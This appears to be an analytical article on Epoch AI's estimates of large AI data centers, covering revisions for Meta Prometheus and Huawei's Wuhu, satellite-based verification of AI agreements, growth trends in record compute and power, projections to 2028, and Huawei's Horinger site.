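The most consequential revision was to Meta Prometheus in Ohio. A June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI listed it as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity in late February, with 490,000 H100e, and again in late May, with 760,000. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for both dates. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had more each time (471,000 and then 686,000), so on the current figures Prometheus was never the largest.

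The main problem was deciding which buildings were running. Meta put many of its servers in large weatherproof tents, and Epoch now thinks none of the site's tents were running in May, because construction was still going on around them. On August 31, infrared drone video showed bright roof vents on four of the six southern tents. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the neighboring gas plant was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use. Epoch then raised its estimate of the site's IT power from 368 to 471 MW.

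That figure narrowly kept Prometheus out of the top five in late November. On November 27, Epoch AI ranked DayOne Nusajaya, in Malaysia, fifth with 473 MW. Three days later, it ranked Prometheus fourth with 676 MW. The increase came from an entry already in Epoch's timeline. Project documents suggested that two gas plants would be fully operational by about then, and drone images from September were consistent with this. Epoch has not reported seeing the additional tents in operation.

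Epoch has also misidentified cooling equipment. Its cooling tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Epoch might not have noticed a smaller error, such as 30% or 40%.

Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans to count. New Carlisle is one of these sites, so Epoch estimates its power from regulatory filings, chip efficiency and outside reports. The 77–118% range therefore doesn't apply to New Carlisle, which the hub ranked first by IT power until the end of November. Amazon provided one useful check on the site in October 2025, when the head of its cloud business said that about 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch concluded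 that this matched the seven buildings it believed to be operational.

Epoch's estimate of a site's computing capacity can change even when its power estimate barely does. On November 6, 2026, Epoch cut its capacity estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate went from 199 to 197 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The capacity estimate fell because Epoch changed its assumptions about which chips the site holds. It had assumed about 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and now assumes 22,800 of them, along with two other Huawei chip models and 83,600 of Nvidia's H20 chips. The buildings would look much the same from above with either set of chips.

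The dataset behind the June analysis mistakenly included a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so anyone who added up the rows would have counted Omaha twice. But Epoch's public change logs and dated snapshots make revisions much easier to trace than they would be in a private database.

### Secrecy and the verification of agreements

In response to Heim and Pilz's doubts about satellite monitoring, the Federation of American Scientists study argues that images are still useful for checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating capacity. Its author had worked on the hub, so the study isn't an outside audit of Epoch's methods.

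Its case study of Khazna's Ajman data center is the stronger of the two. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Images showed that construction was too far behind to meet that deadline, and workers were still completing the roof in November 2025. By then Khazna had given December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". An outside observer with free or cheap images could have seen that the project was falling behind its original schedule.

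The case study of Colossus 1 gives less support to power estimates. According to the case study, Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would have been consistent with many other figures. The turbine count was more useful. After the public complained about turbines without permits, xAI began to remove them, and an image from October 2025 showed 12, within the 15 that its permit then allowed.

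The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The author concedes that images can't measure computing capacity directly, and the revision at Wuhu supports Heim and Pilz's concern about chip types. But Heim and Pilz seem to have been too pessimistic about power. Epoch's estimates are rough, but in January 2026 they were accurate enough to show that Musk's gigawatt claim was wrong.

Companies will find it hard to keep a large new campus secret once someone knows roughly where to look. The chips inside and the customer's identity are easier to conceal. A developer that wanted to hide computing capacity could spread it over smaller sites or use buildings without visible cooling, although Epoch expects such buildings to become less practical as chips use more power in a given space.

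The Federation's study recommends satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes images for nuclear safeguards. Epoch's error figures suggest how such monitoring might work for power. If an agreement limited each site to 500 MW of IT power, and estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, inspectors would need an estimate of about 700 MW to be 90% confident that a site had broken the limit. An estimate of 550 MW would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

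A limit on computing capacity would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would also need to know which chips a data center uses. For that, they would probably need declarations from operators, sales records or access to the buildings. They could then use images to check whether a declaration was plausible, much as the turbine count at Colossus 1 was used to check compliance with a permit.

Drones helped Epoch establish which tents were running at Prometheus, but a government may not allow foreign drones near its data centers. Thermal satellites could partly substitute for drones. SatVu, a British company, launched one called HotSat-2 in March 2026. It has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the study's author expects to be sharp enough to pick up useful heat signatures from individual buildings.

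## What the data show about the buildout

According to Epoch AI, the hub's 96 sites had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power in late November 2026. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at about 11 GW, though the sites normally draw less than their full capacity. At Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the sites cost roughly $570 billion.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch's data, showed 76 sites operating and 20 under construction on November 18. The operating sites average about 200 MW of IT power each, but the five largest account for a quarter of the total. The table shows the four largest sites by power in late November.

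| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 1,210 |

New Carlisle was first by power but third by computing capacity because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt than the Nvidia chips at the other three sites. The fifth site by computing capacity, Google's Pryor (North), had 637,000 H100e and wasn't among the top five by power. The figures in the last column are somewhat uncertain because Epoch has had to infer the type of chip at many sites. By the end of November, Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which put it first on both measures.

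### How fast the record is rising

In June 2026 Epoch AI measured how quickly the computing capacity of the largest single site was growing. The researchers took every dated estimate since August 2024, when Colossus 1 launched, and kept only those that set a new capacity record. The record rose from 80,000 H100e at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta Prometheus in May 2026. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of record capacity over time and found growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months.

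Epoch says it fitted its trend to ten past records, but its published table has nine. Fitting the trend to those nine gives the same growth rate and starting value, so the discrepancy doesn't seem to matter.

The small number of records matters more. The nine records come from only five sites, and seven of them come from New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and Prometheus. The line covers less than two years, so moving one opening date by a few months can noticeably change its slope. Picking the maximum also favors overestimates, because a site that Epoch has overestimated is more likely to look like a record.

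To see how much such errors matter, Epoch ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed the capacities and dates, picked out the records again and refitted the line. For record sites, it assumed that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and three months on date, and it allowed larger errors for other sites. The growth rates ran from 2.3× a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1× at the 95th, or from about 5-fold to 26-fold over two years. Epoch calls the range illustrative rather than a true confidence interval, partly because the simulations can't add a large site that nobody has found. It thinks at least one record is probably missing.

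Prometheus's figures were later corrected, but removing both of its records raises the growth rate only to about 3.5× a year. Adding Colossus 2's figures for June and the end of November does not change that rate. A seven-month doubling time therefore describes the past two years fairly well, though anything from five to ten months would fit within Epoch's range.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives the same growth rate, about 3.3× a year since 2022, for the total capacity of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025 the record site held 470,000 H100e, about 2.3% of all capacity sold by then. If both growth rates are right, that share has been fairly stable. That would mean the record has been rising because the world has more and better chips, with no sign that companies are concentrating them in fewer places.

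Power is growing more slowly than computing capacity. In September Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or about 2.3× a year. For computing capacity to grow 3.3× a year, sites would need to get about 40% more computing from each watt every year. That is close to the improvement of about a third a year that Pilz and colleagues found in the earlier database. The comparison is rough because the records for power and computing capacity can belong to different sites, and the low end of Epoch's range for growth in computing capacity is also 2.3× a year.

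### How long a gigawatt takes to build

In its launch post, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it had studied would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. In its November newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) emphasized the faster end of that range, with a headline about builds of two years or less.

Epoch AI measures a buildout's timeline from the date when land clearing or construction is first visible in images or documented in permits. The second milestone is the first sign that a building is operating. The last is the earliest date when total facility power is expected to reach 1 GW, even if the rest of the campus is unfinished. Because permits and good images are available only occasionally, a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch first records it as above 1 GW.

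All five 1 GW dates were still forecasts when Epoch published the range, and all five proved too early. Abilene's builders started in mid-2024, so the original forecast of July 2026 implied a build time of about two years. The hub's current date of November 1 implies nearly two and a half. Colossus 2 was still very fast, reaching 1 GW in 13 to 16 months if work began in February 2025, the date of Epoch's first entry for the site.

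The sample also favors quick projects. Epoch chose sites it expected to reach 1 GW soon, so a campus that started at the same time and stalled would be missing. The range shows what the fastest builders can do, but a new project's schedule should allow more time.

### Projections to 2028

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest planned site by power. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI projected that it would have about 2,263 MW of IT power when finished in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle comes next with 1,925 MW, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico with 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion with 1,632 MW, all in 2028. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027.

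These projects imply slower growth than the recent trend. The increase from 1,246 MW at the end of November 2026 to 2,263 MW about a year and a half later works out to roughly 1.5× a year, compared with 2.3× since mid-2024.

Epoch predicted part of this slowdown. In June it expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the record would start returning to the trend. It expected a Google site called Goodnight to reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, a site in Iowa called QTS Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November, and Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

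The word "trend" is loose even here, because Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would both have been below the fitted line, though within Epoch's 90% prediction interval. The line passes 4.4 million H100e in mid-November 2027 and 5.2 million at the start of 2028.

On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by nearly 40%, from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e. Epoch now expects fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips there and about 202,000 of the older B300s. The change log records no major change to the site's power, so the cut came from the new guess about chips. The new figure is well below the prediction interval for that date. The site also seems to be behind schedule. In June, Epoch expected it to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, which would have made it the third largest in the world, but it wasn't in the top five later that month.

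The largest computing capacity now projected is 5.1 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2028, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. That would be about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, more than twice the ratio at Abilene, so the projection depends heavily on new chips arriving on time. Even if they do, record capacity would have grown only about 1.9× a year from the end of November 2026. If it instead continued to double every seven months, it would exceed 12 million H100e by late 2028.

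This is fairly good evidence of a slowdown through 2027, since a site that will break the record by then would normally be visible already. It is weaker evidence for late 2028, because the hub leaves out projects that haven't started construction and existing sites can expand. A builder who starts with an existing warehouse can also reach a gigawatt in little more than a year, as happened with Colossus 2. Epoch thinks delays are more likely than accelerations, and after reviewing the known candidates it concluded that the record was unlikely to rise faster than the trend through 2028.

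A lack of money could also slow construction. In June, Epoch AI found that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity. Both can be true because companies can borrow or sell shares, although doing so makes later projects more dependent on investors.

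### Where the sites are and who uses them

The United States has most of the hub's largest sites. Texas has 14, followed by Ohio and Virginia with 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa with 4 each. Epoch has searched hardest in the United States, so these counts can't establish the American share of the world total.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate the capacity of American data centers of all kinds at 56 GW at the end of 2026, and China's at over 24 GW. By their figures, the United States has about half of the world's data center capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that it had about 75% of the AI computing performance in their 2025 dataset. This suggests that AI computing is more concentrated in the United States than data centers in general are, but the Chinese figures are uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's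 capacity differ by a factor of 15.

In the United States, the companies that develop the best-known AI models often rent their chips. Epoch's June dataset doesn't list OpenAI or Anthropic as the owner of any site. It lists OpenAI as a user of sites whose chips belong to Oracle, Microsoft, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic uses chips owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack. Google and Meta mostly use their own. Microsoft owns the Fairwater sites and also rents from CoreWeave and Nscale.

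Several developers can share one site. The June dataset lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as users of Colossus 2. A site's users can also change. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but the dataset lists Anthropic as the site's user even in the rows for 2024, so the column seems to show the current user rather than the user at the time.

#### Huawei's site at Horinger

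*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers and probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, and three of these appeared to be running. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower at one building. Another showed colored "ghosts" on some fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture.

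Cottier and Bye estimated that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, compared with about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200 and B300. The total is 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's 1.11 million. The top of the interval would be 13%.

Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. It had 5.6 times as much IT power as the 170 MW that Epoch AI lists for Horinger, and about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. On these figures, most of the gap comes from Horinger being a much smaller data center, although Cottier and Bye emphasize that American export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency.

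The cooling model gives 286 MW for Horinger's four buildings, while the hub projects 216 MW once all four are running. Epoch reduces the site's chip capacity to reflect a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the area, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. Full racks would raise Horinger's computing capacity to about 107,000 H100e, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's.

Horinger took 20 months from the start of land clearing to its first operating building, which is not slow by American standards. But Epoch expects it to reach only 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when the largest American sites should have millions of H100e.

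One site can't show China's total computing capacity, but Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data center hubs and thought only two of the sites they reviewed, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch had cut its estimate for Wuhu to 53,000 H100e six days before the post appeared, so Wuhu now seems to be smaller than Horinger.

Bloomberg reported in July 2026 on a facility of roughly 1 GW for Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer. Epoch doesn't seem to count it as operating at that size, because it would then be several times larger than Horinger, and Cottier and Bye would presumably have named it. The hub might still list it as under construction, or under a landlord's name, as it does with the VNET site that ByteDance may be using.

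### From buildings to training runs

In 2025 Epoch argued that single sites could support 5× yearly growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer can reach that rate even though the size of the largest site on record has grown by only 3.3× a year, by using a larger share of a site, training for longer or keeping the chips busier. Epoch also wrote in the June analysis that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models.

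The room left depends on the size of today's training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people often overestimate the computation needed to train the company's models, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

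That is very little for a large site. If chips achieve a third of their peak 8-bit performance, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 million seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓) ≈ 20,000 H100e.

Training with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as many chips. Either way, the run would occupy only 2–5% of the New Carlisle data center, which Anthropic uses. Epoch was probably right that large sites leave room for training compute to grow rapidly, but that spare capacity also makes a site's size a poor guide to how much compute went into a particular model.

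A training run may use only part of a site, while the rest runs smaller experiments, serves customers or trains other models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing capacity. Outsiders would need something like this to estimate the size of a training run from the size of a site. They would also need to know how the chips are connected, since a site may contain more than one cluster and a cluster can span several campuses. Epoch notes that clusters spanning campuses are uncommon, and that developers have so far demonstrated them only at scales smaller than the largest training runs.

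Site size may matter more for the next models. McCandlish's figure doesn't cover every Claude model, and the most capable ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's next larger model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations with 16-bit numbers. On the same assumptions as before, training it in 90 days would take about 585,000 H100e, or 70% of New Carlisle's capacity. If Nesov is right, only a handful of existing sites could each train it alone in that time.

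Nesov was replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which had argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing capacity. The worry is reasonable, because at Abilene's ratio of chips to power, 20,000 to 40,000 H100e need only about 16 to 32 MW of IT power, far below the hub's usual threshold of 100 MW. A developer could train a model on that many chips at a site Epoch isn't looking for. Nesov answered that how bad the news is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and that models beyond the current best would still need more, even with better algorithms.
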